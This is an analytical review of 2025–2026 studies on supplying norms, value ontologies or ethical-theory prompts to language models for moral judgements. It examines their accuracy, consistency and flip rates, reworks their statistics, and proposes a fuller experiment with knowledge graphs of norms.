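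Two studies from 2026 measure how supplying norms or values changes a model's answers. One supplies rules of thumb from a plain list, and the other supplies an ontology of values. Neither supplies a graph of norms with relations like "overrides", and both measure accuracy, not whether a verdict stays the same when the question is reworded.

### Matching a story to a norm

In *IREA*, Han, Yeom and Kim introduce what they call normative RAG, in which software retrieves rules of thumb and adds them to the prompt before the model gives a moral verdict. The older approach, used for the Delphi system, is to train the model to make moral judgements. Han and colleagues object that norms differ between communities and change over time, so developers would have to keep retraining the model and might damage its other abilities.

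The main test uses Scruples, a dataset of anecdotes that people posted on a Reddit forum to ask whether they were in the wrong. The model reads a story and answers "Right" or "Wrong", and the reference answer is the forum readers' verdict.

Finding the right norm is harder than finding the right fact. A question about Chile shares the word "Chile" with the triple that answers it. But in one Scruples story, the narrator's partner secretly arranges with their boss for the narrator to take leave for an overseas holiday, and the narrator refuses to go. The relevant rule of thumb is that you should consult your partner about major decisions, and it has hardly a word in common with the story. Han and colleagues' method, also called IREA, tries to bridge this gap by rewriting both texts in the same form:

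1. GPT-4o-mini reads the story and writes down the situation and the behaviour that someone might object to, leaving out names and incidental details.
2. It splits each norm into the situation in which the norm applies and the behaviour that the norm requires.
3. An encoder converts each of these descriptions into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Software ranks the norms by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the story's vector.
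5. The judging model receives the original story with the top one, three, five or ten norms.

The ranking in step 4 uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction:

$$\text{sim}(s, r) = \frac{v_s \cdot v_r}{\lVert v_s \rVert \, \lVert v_r \rVert}$$

Here $v_s$ is the vector for the story and $v_r$ is the vector for the norm. Han and colleagues separate situation from behaviour, an idea they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who argued that people interpret an action through its context. For example, refusing a request can be reasonable in one setting and rude in another.

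Rewriting improves the search. In the main setup, with both stories and norms rewritten, the norm paired with a story came first 35% of the time, compared with 21% for the original texts. Rewriting only the stories gave 31%, and rewriting only the norms gave 20%, slightly worse than no rewriting. Most of the benefit evidently comes from reducing a long story to the part that matters morally.

The holiday story is one of the failures. When GPT-4o-mini split the norm about consulting your partner, it added its own examples, such as moving to a new city or changing jobs. The norm then no longer resembled the story, so the software retrieved a different norm about setting boundaries on your labour and time. IREA relies on a language model to determine whether using up a partner's leave is a "major decision", and the model can make mistakes when it rewrites the story or the norm.

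Another failure involves a relevant norm that is about the wrong person. In one story, the narrator secretly reads a partner's messages to an ex. The software retrieved a norm about ending a relationship with someone who repeatedly violates your privacy, and the judging model decided that the narrator was right. A plain list of norms doesn't record which person in the story each one is about.

### Norms that already take a side

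Scruples doesn't include norms, so Han and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write one for each of the 1,466 test stories. These norms formed the first list the software searched. The second list contains 2,000 norms derived from another dataset of posts from the same kind of forum. Without a norm, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the readers 70.7% of the time. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the norms IREA chose and with the norm Claude wrote for each story.

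| Source of the norms | 1 norm | 3 norms | 5 norms | 10 norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's norm for this story | 86.2% | – | – | – |
| List with one norm per test story | 71.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 76.7% |
| Separately built list | 66.4% | 70.6% | 71.4% | 72.0% |

The first row is weaker evidence for norms than it appears, because the norms themselves come close to stating a verdict. In one story, someone punches another person three times for rubbing snow in their face. Claude's norm forbids violence in response to playful or minor provocations, "even if you have warned someone beforehand". Another norm recommends leaving a partner who refuses to trust you "despite your faithful behavior and honesty". General rules of thumb don't usually contain clauses like these. To write them, Claude had to read the story and take a side.

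The problem would be worse if Claude had also seen the readers' verdicts when it wrote the norms. Han and colleagues follow a procedure from an earlier study and print many of their prompts, but not the one for writing norms, so it is unclear whether it did. If Claude did see the verdicts, the 86% mostly shows that GPT-4o-mini can use a norm that hints at the answer. If it didn't, the 15-point gain may largely reflect that Claude agrees with the forum more often than GPT-4o-mini does, and that a single sentence is enough to convey Claude's judgement to GPT-4o-mini.

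Asking Claude for its own verdicts on the same stories would have helped distinguish between these explanations. Han and colleagues also had four smaller models write norms, but they used those norms only to test the search. Giving those norms to the judging model would have shown how much its accuracy depends on the norm's source.

The separate list is a much fairer test, because nobody wrote its norms for these stories. The best result with it is 72.0%, or 19 more correct verdicts out of 1,466 than with no norms. By the sign test, a lead of 19 is statistically significant at the conventional threshold only if the verdicts with and without norms differed on fewer than about 85 stories. That seems unlikely, since GPT-4o-mini gave a net 64 fewer correct verdicts when supplied with a single norm from this list, which means at least 64 verdicts changed. The 72.0% is also the best result from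 four list lengths. None of the four competing search methods beat 70.7% with this list at any length.

Even this list may overlap with Scruples, whose anecdotes come from the same forum. Han and colleagues call the list independent but don't report checking for shared posts. If there are any, the small gain could be even smaller.

### The effect of a norm from another story

The published scores also allow a rough estimate of what happens when the model receives a norm from the first list that Claude wrote for a different story. Let $h$ be the share of stories for which the search finds the story's own norm, and $A$ the accuracy with one norm. If the model is right 86.15% of the time when it receives the story's own norm, its accuracy on the remaining stories is

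$$x = \frac{A - 0.8615\,h}{1 - h}$$

| What the software searches with | Own norm found | Accuracy with one norm | Implied accuracy with another story's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original story | 21% | 68.6% | 64% |
| A rewritten story | 24% | 69.8% | 65% |
| The story plus an invented norm | 25% | 69.3% | 64% |
| An invented norm alone | 30% | 71.1% | 65% |
| Situation and behaviour (IREA) | 35% | 71.8% | 64% |

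The last column hardly varies, so the five methods seem to differ in accuracy almost entirely because some find the story's own norm more often. When a method doesn't find it, GPT-4o-mini does about six points worse than it would with no norm.

This calculation assumes that the stories whose norms are easy to find aren't unusually easy or hard to judge. The separate list provides a check, because it never contains the story's own norm. With one norm from that list, the five methods scored between 65% and 67%, close to the estimate. A single norm that only resembles the case thus made GPT-4o-mini's judgements worse overall. Supplying more norms probably helped partly because a longer selection from the first list is more likely to include the story's own norm (59% of the time with five), and partly because a poor norm does less damage when other norms accompany it.

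The two weaker models in the study gained more from the norms. With norms from the separate list, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.8% to between 63% and 66%, and Gemma 2 9B from 63.0% to between 67% and 68%. Han and colleagues conclude that norms help models with weaker moral judgement more, and there are enough stories here to take the pattern seriously. However, this isn't an obvious reason to use normative RAG, since Qwen with ten norms still scored lower than GPT-4o-mini with none.

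The results also do not show that the weaker models were applying the norms. The experiment did not test randomly chosen norms, and any list of rules might prompt a model to check more closely for misconduct. Without norms, Qwen's F1 score was almost three points lower than its accuracy, which often happens when a model favours one of two verdicts. With ten norms from the separate list, the gap nearly disappeared. Some of Qwen's gain may therefore come from giving the two verdicts more evenly, and random norms might have had the same effect.

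The comparison is also slightly unfair to the arm without norms. In every arm, the judging model had to answer "Right" or "Wrong" immediately, with no reasoning. But in IREA, GPT-4o-mini analyses the story in a separate step before anything is retrieved. Another arm without norms, in which the model writes down the situation and the behaviour before judging, would be easy to add and would show whether the norms add anything to that analysis.

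### Etiquette and textbook ethics

Norms appear far more useful on the study's other dataset, NormAd, where models judge whether somebody's behaviour is socially acceptable in a particular country. GPT-4o-mini scored 80.1% without norms, 97.9% with the right norm from the dataset, and between 95% and 96% with norms that IREA retrieved.

This task is different because what people in a given country consider polite is a fact about that country, and the norm states it. Supplying the norm helps a model that lacks this information, much as supplying facts about an invented drug does. Simple retrieval without rewriting already reached 95% with five norms, so the more sophisticated search made little difference to GPT-4o-mini.

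Han and colleagues also left out NormAd's neutral stories, reasoning that a model could predict them correctly only if it received irrelevant norms. The remaining 1,818 stories all have a yes-or-no answer. This simplifies the test but removes the cases that would show whether norms make a model too quick to judge. Pham and colleagues found that highlighting relevant triples made a model worse at recognising when a graph lacked the answer. A supplied norm could easily make a model similarly worse at recognising when nobody in a story has done anything objectionable, which is common in the stories people bring when they ask for moral advice.

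Some tests treat ethics even more like a body of facts. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,018 college-level questions based on 20 computer science textbooks for *GraphRAG-Bench*, which compares nine systems that build graphs or similar structures from text. AI ethics is one of the 16 fields the questions cover. Experts wrote out the reasoning behind each reference answer, so a grader can check whether a model reached the right answer for a good reason.

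That check would be valuable in ethics, where a model can often be right by answering "wrong" after any story about a quarrel. But a textbook question about ethics tests whether the model knows what the field teaches, and a model can know that and still judge an actual quarrel poorly. A score for one field is also imprecise. If the questions were spread evenly, each field would have about 64, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

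### An ontology of values

*Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents OG-MAR, a graph-based system that tries to predict how a particular person answered a survey question about values. It receives a description of the person, such as a 58-year-old Han Chinese woman with a rural household registration, and a question, such as what the primary purpose of marriage is. The reference answer is the one that person gave. One question is whether the person would object to having Jews as neighbours. A model scores a point for correctly predicting "yes", so a high score is not a sign of good moral judgement.

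The ontology has 76 classes: 12 broad domains from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their beliefs, and 64 narrower categories within them. To link the categories, experts wrote questions such as how economic values influence political culture. OpenAI's o4-mini then proposed relations, with the survey answers of one of 120 people in front of it each time. Two groups of social science researchers and students reviewed the proposals, dropped those they couldn't agree on, and kept 150 relations. Here are four of them:

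| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Exclusivism | severely undermines | Outgroup Tolerance |
| Work Success Beliefs | reinforces | Work Obligation Attitudes |
| Bribe Experience | may reduce | Interpersonal Trust |
| Immigration Effects Perception | significantly reduces | Generalized Trust |

These are claims about which attitudes influence which, not norms. An accurate one could help to predict an answer without implying anything about what is right. The fourth is unclear even as a prediction, because "Immigration Effects Perception" covers both the view that immigration has good effects and the view that it has bad ones, and it would be odd if both reduced trust.

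The relations are also the same for everyone. If religious exclusivism undermines tolerance more in one country than in another, the ontology can't represent the difference. This is strange for a tool meant to correct cultural bias, so any culture-specific information has to reach the model some other way.

OG-MAR supplies a language model with values drawn from World Values Survey respondents. A classifier picks the domains the question seems to concern, and software retrieves a few relations from them, typically three to nine. It also retrieves the five respondents whose demographic descriptions best match the target person's, along with summaries of their values. The language model then answers five times, each time in the role of one respondent and with the relations in the prompt. Finally, another call to the same model acts as a judge. It compares the five answers and their reasoning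 and picks the best-supported option, counting votes only when the arguments are about equally good.

For the woman in rural China, the five were three women in China, a man in Canada and a woman in Brazil. The three in China chose having and raising children as the purpose of marriage, the other two chose having someone to care for you in old age, and the judge chose the majority's answer.

### Does the ontology do anything?

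Seo and colleagues tested OG-MAR on regional surveys from Europe, the United States, China, India, Africa and Latin America, reducing most questions to two possible answers. OG-MAR raised average accuracy by 4 to 16 points over the same model answering directly. This gain reflects the combined effect of at least three changes: evidence from similar respondents, the ontology, and the use of several agents.

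Two other conditions help to separate them. ValuesRAG, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, supplies summaries of similar respondents' values but no ontology. The "single-judge" version of OG-MAR supplies both the summaries and the ontology but skips the role-play, so the model answers once. The table shows average accuracy across the six surveys.

| Model | No added material | ValuesRAG: survey evidence | Single judge: survey evidence and ontology | Full OG-MAR |
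|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.0% | 57.3% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 49.9% | 53.4% | 53.1% | 57.0% |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 47.4% | 56.1% | 56.3% | 63.2% |

The figure for ValuesRAG with EXAONE is the average of the six regional scores. Seo and colleagues print 56.3%, apparently transposing two digits.

Survey evidence raised every model's score. Adding the ontology, the change between the second and third columns, noticeably improved only Gemini's score. The role-play then added three to seven points for every model except GPT-4o mini. Repeated attempts alone don't explain this gain, since sampling several answers from the same model and taking a vote lowered the scores of three of the four models.

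ValuesRAG and the single-judge version differ in more than the ontology, including in how they prepare and select the summaries, so this comparison doesn't isolate the ontology's effect. The single-judge scores on the American survey are 60.00%, 62.22%, 57.77% and 64.44%. Allowing for rounding, all four are whole multiples of 1/45, as they would be if that version had answered only 45 questions there. The full system's scores on the same survey don't fit this pattern, so the two versions may not have answered the same questions.

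The American survey strongly affects the result because it counts for a sixth of the average, despite supplying only 75 of the 2,000 test cases, and because the single judge did best against ValuesRAG on it. Averaged over the other five surveys, the single judge trails ValuesRAG by 0.5 to 1.7 points on three of the models and leads by 1.8 on Gemini, so the ontology may well contribute nothing.

The topic classifier's errors are another reason to doubt that relevant relations produced the gain. The classifier chooses which part of the ontology the model receives, and on the Chinese survey its first choice was the right domain for only 34% of questions. Yet the full system beat ValuesRAG on that survey by between five and nine points. If relevant relations were responsible, one would expect such frequent errors to reduce the gain.

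A direct test would be to run OG-MAR with no relations. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Seo and colleagues vary the number of relations from one to nine but never try zero. One relation tended to do worse than three, and more than three made little difference or slightly lowered the scores. The lower scores with one relation are the best evidence in the paper that the relations matter, but they don't establish whether three are better than none. Another simple check would be to reverse the relations, so that religious exclusivism promotes tolerance, and see whether the predictions change.

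The agents' written reasoning can't settle the question. The agents often cite the relations, but each agent was instructed to apply all of them explicitly. Nine raters gave the retrieved relations an average relevance score of 3.6 out of 5. They didn't rate any other system for comparison, and a relation can be relevant to a question without affecting the answer.

Some of the larger gains may have little to do with values. On the Chinese survey, Qwen 2.5 scored 27% without added material and 52% with OG-MAR, while EXAONE rose from 29% to 63%. Even though some questions had more than two options, 27% is suspiciously low, and ignorance of Chinese attitudes is unlikely to explain it, since the Chinese company Alibaba developed Qwen. The models may have misread the answer scales and learned how to use them from the retrieved examples. A useful baseline would have been to guess the most common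 answer to each question, which can never score below 50% on two-way questions and might well score above 63%.

### Ethical theories in the prompt

A prompt can give a model ethical guidance by describing a moral theory, without a list or an ontology. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) compares such prompts on four datasets of moral scenarios, using 12 open models with 3 billion to 123 billion parameters. As in Scruples, the model chooses between two verdicts, and accuracy is agreement with the dataset's labels.

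The prompts add guidance in stages. The simplest is a request for a verdict alone, and the next adds a request to reason first, without specifying the kind of reasoning. Others include an ethical framework made up of a system of values and a moral theory. One pairs the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten universal values with care ethics, which stresses empathy and the duties that come with relationships. The final group specifies a way of reasoning instead, such as weighing harms against benefits, considering everyone affected, or reasoning from first principles.

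Asking models to reason before giving a verdict raised average accuracy in every model family. More structured prompts helped further, and small and medium-sized models benefited most. The largest gains came from combining Schwartz's values with care ethics and from reasoning from first principles.

Of the two winning prompts, the one about Schwartz and care ethics supplies values, while the one about first principles supplies none and tells the model to derive its verdict from basic definitions and axioms that it has to come up with itself. If both work about equally well, much of the benefit may come from making the model reason in an orderly way, and the choice of values in the prompt may matter less. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude, more optimistically, that value and ethical frameworks bring models' judgements closer to human norms.

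Their design makes it hard to tell which part of a framework is responsible for its results. They always combine a value system with a theory because they consider values alone too abstract and theories alone too rigid. That may be right, but the best combination could owe its result to Schwartz's values, to care ethics or to both. Four value systems and eight theories also give 32 possible pairs, and the best of these will look somewhat better than it is unless the experimenter confirms the result on new scenarios.

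The same doubt applies to retrieved norms. A prompt that asks for careful reasoning takes almost no effort and needs no list, search or ontology, so it's the natural baseline for testing whether supplied norms improve moral verdicts. Han and colleagues' judging model, GPT-4o-mini, had to answer without reasoning first, so a few sentences of reasoning might have produced the same small gain as the separate list.

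## Asking the same ethical question in different ways

A flip rate measures how often a model's verdict changes across several versions of the same dilemma. The versions may differ in wording, narrator, the order of the options, or the ethical theory that the question brings to mind. Measuring a flip rate doesn't require reference answers, which the studies of supplied norms and values used to score verdicts.

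The versions mustn't differ in anything morally relevant, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives a factual example. A language model was asked to paraphrase a question about somebody's nationality and produced one about their ethnic background, which may have a different answer. Showing the model the right answer fixed such problems. Many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer to show it, so somebody has to check the versions.

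### How often a model disagrees with itself

A model can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Suppose it blames the narrator of a story in nine out of ten runs. If an experimenter asks once about the original and once about a reworded version, the two verdicts will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even if the rewording has no effect. A flip rate therefore means little until we know how often the model's verdict changes between identical prompts.

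In a test with 129,156 judgements, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in 11 ways:

- Three surface changes removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as unusually warm weather.
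- Two changes in point of view retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but dropped the forum's own vocabulary.
- Six persuasive additions included lines like "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. Four other models then judged every version, choosing one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or no verdict. A flip is a verdict that differs from the model's majority verdict over three runs on the original post.

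Surface changes flipped 7.5% of verdicts, persuasive additions 10.8%, and changes in point of view 24.3%. The models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of the posts even when the prompts were identical. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips from surface changes are largely noise.

I don't think the numbers quite support this, because the two rates count different things.

 
Self-disagreement is the share of posts on which three runs weren't unanimous, while a flip compares a single run with a majority. If a model gives one verdict with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, the chances of these two events are

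$$\text{three runs not unanimous} = 3p(1-p)$$

$$\text{fourth run differs from the majority} = p(1-p)\,[1 + 4p(1-p)]$$

The ratio of the second to the first is between one third and two thirds for any $p$, so chance alone should produce considerably fewer flips than the self-disagreement rate suggests. The middle column of the table applies that ratio to each model.

| Model | Self-disagreement | Flips expected by chance | Surface flips | Point-of-view flips |
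|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

The ranges are approximate because the calculation assumes that a model's answers vary between only two verdicts. Even so, chance could explain all of DeepSeek's surface flips but probably not those of the other three models. GPT-4.1's surface flip rate is higher than its full self-disagreement rate. Trivial edits therefore seem to have a small effect beyond chance.

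Changing the point of view had a much larger effect than chance for every model. Two different models disagreed about the same original post 29% of the time on average, so changing the point of view mattered nearly as much as changing the model.

Some of these flips may be defensible, because people describe their own quarrels selectively and a reader might reasonably trust a neutral account more. The paper also describes evaluation prompts tailored to each format, so the instructions may have changed along with the narrator. Across all 11 kinds of rewriting, 12.4% of verdicts flipped, but only 58% of those flips, or about 7% of all verdicts, changed whether the narrator was blamed.

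The persuasive additions are harder to interpret, because a claim that everybody thinks you overreacted is some evidence that you did. In one post, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Oddly, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question.

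### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept 100 posts unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Letting the model answer in any form changed 55%.

They conclude that such choices matter more than anything else they varied. This may be true, but the sample makes it hard to tell. It contained equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, whereas more than half of all verdicts in the main test blamed the other person. That verdict is by far the most stable. A sample with so many unstable cases would show more flips after any change and more self-disagreement.

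Another problem with the 55% figure is that it relies on a language model to sort free-form answers into the five verdicts, a task on which two people agreed only 66% of the time. Still, the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, which is probably too large a drop for sorting errors alone to explain. People who want advice rarely ask for one of five labels, so a flip rate from a forced choice may be a poor guide to the advice they get.

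Letting the model reason at length didn't obviously help. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, had an overall flip rate of 19.4% on all 1,200 original and rewritten posts.

### Ten pairs and nine pairs

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It made a cleaner comparison by having each model answer both instantly and after reasoning. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. In both modes, every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs.

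Ten pairs are too few to estimate the flip rate precisely, so the apparent advantage over 24% may not be real. With one flip in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%, and with no flips, it still reaches 31%. A yes-or-no verdict also has fewer ways to flip than a choice among five options.

Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten stable pairs to nine when they reasoned first. This isn't evidence that reasoning makes a model less consistent, because the models' verdicts varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios even when the prompts were identical. Such variation could also explain an apparent improvement in DeepSeek, whose verdicts depended on details such as a person's race or age in three of ten scenarios without reasoning and in one of ten with it.

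In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report much more alarming contradiction rates of up to 78%. They wrote four scenarios and, for each, three questions meant to suggest the same ethical theory without naming it. The theories were deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their results; and virtue ethics, which considers the character of the person acting. Software and human annotators translated the answers of three small open models into formal logic and looked for contradictions between each pair of answers.

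The 78% figure comes from one scenario under one theory, where seven of nine pairs were contradictory. Several other combinations of scenario and theory had no contradictions. Adding up the published tables gives 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or 18%.

Even that is probably too high. In the scenario behind the 78%, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. One question is whether it is right to lie to her, and another is whether it is right to tell her the truth. A model could answer these differently without contradicting itself, just as it could reject two false claims about a capital city without contradicting itself.

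The translation into logic can also create contradictions. In a scenario about library funding, Llama produced one answer in which favouring small branches was "morally justifiable" and another in which favouring busy ones could be too. These answers are compatible, since more than one policy can be justifiable. But the translation turned the first into a strict obligation, which ruled out the second. The main text reports no repeated runs on identical prompts, so we don't know how many of the 19 contradictions would have appeared without rewording.

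### Scoring agreement between rules of thumb

Counting flips requires a verdict, and many answers to moral questions don't contain a clear one. An older method, SaGE (short for Semantic Graph Entropy), instead compares the principles behind the answers. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, applied it to 10,000 moral questions and 11 models, in these steps:

1. A language model writes five paraphrases of each question.
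2. The model under test answers each paraphrase.
3. A language model reads each question and answer and writes the rule of thumb that the answer seems to follow.
4. An encoder turns each rule into a vector, and software measures the distance between every pair of vectors.
5. A formula combines the distances into one score, where 1 means that all the rules are the same.

The formula is clearest in an early version of the work, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024). With the scaling that SaGE later added, it is

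$$\text{score} = 1 - \bar{d} \times \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

where $n$ is the number of rules, $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between two rules, and $p_i$ is rule $i$'s share of the total distance. The fraction is an entropy, a measure of how evenly the distance is spread among the rules. (The later paper prints similarity where distance belongs and leaves out the minus sign, and without the minus sign scores would be above 1. Both are presumably slips.)

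Suppose that three paraphrases of a question about a friend's cheating partner lead to these rules, with invented distances:

- A: "You should tell a friend if their partner is cheating."
- B: "It's right to be honest with a friend about a cheating partner."
- C: "You shouldn't interfere in other people's relationships."

Rules A and B are 0.1 apart, and C is 0.7 from each of them, so the average distance is 0.5. Each rule's distances to the other two add up to 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.4 for C. Dividing these sums by their total, 3, gives shares of 0.267, 0.267 and 0.467. The entropy of these shares, divided by log 3, is 0.965, and the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.965 = 0.52. Without the entropy, the score would be one minus the average distance, or 0.50, so the entropy makes little difference, at least in this example.

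The "semantic graph" in the name is this set of rules and distances. It isn't a knowledge graph, because it has no named relations and contains no assertions. The model under test never receives it.

SaGE matched human judgements of whether answers were equivalent better than simpler measures did, but its correlation with them was only 0.59. Step 3 can also add inconsistency if the language model writes different rules for answers that mean the same thing.

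The highest score for any model's answers was 0.681. This is GPT-4's score in the early version and GPT-3.5's in the later one, and the two models' other answer scores are swapped as well. In the master's thesis *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Bonagiri (2025) treats GPT-3.5's lead over GPT-4 as evidence that larger models aren't necessarily more consistent, but that lead may be a labelling mistake.

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When Bonagiri and colleagues asked the same question five times, the answers agreed less at higher temperatures, but temperature had almost no effect on agreement across five paraphrases of the question. Turning the randomness off would therefore remove disagreement between answers to identically worded questions, but leave most of the disagreement between paraphrases.

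### Does a rule of thumb make answers more consistent?

Bonagiri and colleagues also ran a test that seems to be the closest yet to comparing ethical consistency with and without grounding. They gave GPT-3.5 a human-written rule of thumb, told it to keep the rule in mind, and asked it 500 hand-picked questions in different wordings. The score rose from 0.438 to 0.548.

The size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-3.5's rules score 0.438 in this test but 0.478 in the main results, even though its scores on three other measures are identical in both. If 0.478 is the right baseline, the gain is 0.07 rather than 0.11. One of the other measures, which compares the meaning of texts, rose only from 0.529 to 0.565.

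The bigger difficulty is interpreting the gain, because every paraphrase came with the same rule and the baseline figures match the scores for extracted rules rather than for the answers themselves. If a model works the supplied rule into each answer, the software will extract much the same rule each time and the score will rise, whether the rule is good or bad. The result is therefore good evidence that the model followed the rule, but weaker evidence that its verdicts became steadier. A test with an irrelevant rule would have helped to separate the two, but neither the paper nor the thesis includes one.

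The test also didn't include retrieval. A person had already picked a suitable norm, and it stayed the same for every wording. A system that searches a store of norms might find a different one for each wording, and could be less consistent than a model given no norms.

### More consistent without judging better

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments. They used 156 dilemmas from classic novels. A logic program had confirmed that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties in any of them. Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and training reinforced the ones it preferred.

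They tested the model on other people's benchmarks before and after training. They also tried the untrained model with four chosen examples of good answers in the prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four chosen examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
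| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training halved how often the model's answers flipped, but the answers were still just as likely to favor whoever told the story. This is also a failure of consistency, because each party to the same quarrel gets the answer that they are right. A low flip rate for one kind of change to the question evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate for another.

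The evidence on quality of judgement comes from choosing the morals of fables and from how often the model accepted the user's framing. The score on fables fell slightly, though by more than chance would explain, and choosing a moral is partly a test of reading. The model itself scored whether it had accepted the framing. A larger model's scores changed in the same direction after training, but the two models' estimates of how often this happened differed widely. The model became much more consistent in one respect, but none of these measures of judgement improved. This is too little evidence to conclude that training for consistency makes judgement worse.

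With the four examples, the model flipped its verdict and sided with the narrator less often than it did after training, but it became far more willing to accept whatever premise the user supplied. It also called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. Randomly chosen examples also cut flips, to 4.3%, but didn't reduce siding with the narrator (48.8%). If almost any added examples can make verdicts steadier, a drop in flips after adding norms wouldn't show that the norms caused it.

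*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that stuck to one ethical framework without being forced to were about two points more accurate, though the difference was often not statistically significant. When the experimenters forced models to stick to one framework, accuracy fell by seven points. The small positive correlation probably arises because easy scenarios lead to both steady reasoning and right answers. The seven-point drop may be due less to consistency than to the considerations the restriction excludes. For example, a model limited to counting benefits can't give weight to a broken promise.

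### Testing a model with a graph of norms

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that runs any of these tests on a model grounded in a knowledge graph of norms. The experiment wouldn't be difficult, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's dilemmas would be a good starting point. It needs four things:

1. **Several versions of each dilemma.** These should include a surface change, a change of narrator and a change in the order of the options. One more version should change something that matters, to catch a model that gives the same verdict regardless.
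2. **The arms of a fair comparison.** The model should answer with no norms, with norms from the graph, with the same norms as plain sentences, with irrelevant norms of equal length, and with reversed norms.
3. **Two ways of retrieving.** In one, the software searches once per dilemma and reuses the same norms for every version. In the other, it searches again each time. The difference between the two flip rates is the inconsistency that comes from the search.
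4. **Repeated runs.** Each prompt should run several times in every arm, and the experimenter should compute self-disagreement and flips in the same way, by comparing one run with one other run.

About 1,000 dilemmas should be enough. If norms cut the flip rate from 24% to 18%, a sign test would detect the difference roughly nine times in ten, even if the flips with and without norms were unrelated.

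The condition with reversed norms is the most informative. If reversed norms reduced flips as much as the real norms did but pushed the verdicts the other way, the added consistency would come from the model following whatever norms it was given.

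## What a score for ethical grounding measures

A flip rate covers only one of the four quantities that a single ethics score can mix:

- how often the software finds the right norm
- how often the model follows the norm it receives
- how often the verdict matches the reference answer
- how often the verdict stays the same when only the wording changes

Finding the right norm and reaching the reference verdict don't always go together. In the etiquette test in *IREA*, the search ranked a story's own norm first only 30% of the time. Yet Qwen2.5-7B judged 92.9% of the stories correctly with the top-ranked norm, close to the 95.3% it reached with the story's own norm. On the Reddit stories, the search did slightly better (35%), but accuracy was only 67.9%, against 79.0% with the story's own norm. Etiquette norms presumably overlap a lot, so a similar norm often works just as well, but it still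 counts as a failure in a retrieval score.

### One hundred dilemmas

Suppose a graph holds one norm for each of 100 dilemmas, and each dilemma has two possible verdicts. The norms match the crowd's verdict in 70 dilemmas. A grounded model always receives the norm for the dilemma and always follows it. The same model without norms matches the crowd in 78 dilemmas and changes its verdict in 10 when somebody rewords the question.

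| Measure | Grounded model | Ungrounded model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict matches the stored norm | 100% | 48% to 92% |
| Verdict is stable | 100% | 90% |
| Verdict agrees with the crowd | 70% | 78% |

The range in the first row follows from the other numbers. Let $x$ be the number of dilemmas in which the norm and the ungrounded model both agree with the crowd. They both disagree with it in $100 - 70 - 78 + x = x - 48$ dilemmas, where they must agree with each other because there are only two possible verdicts. They therefore match in $2x - 48$ dilemmas, and since $x$ can be anything from 48 to 70, that number ranges from 48 to 92. An adherence score needs an ungrounded baseline because a model that was never given the norms could still match them in 92% of dilemmas.

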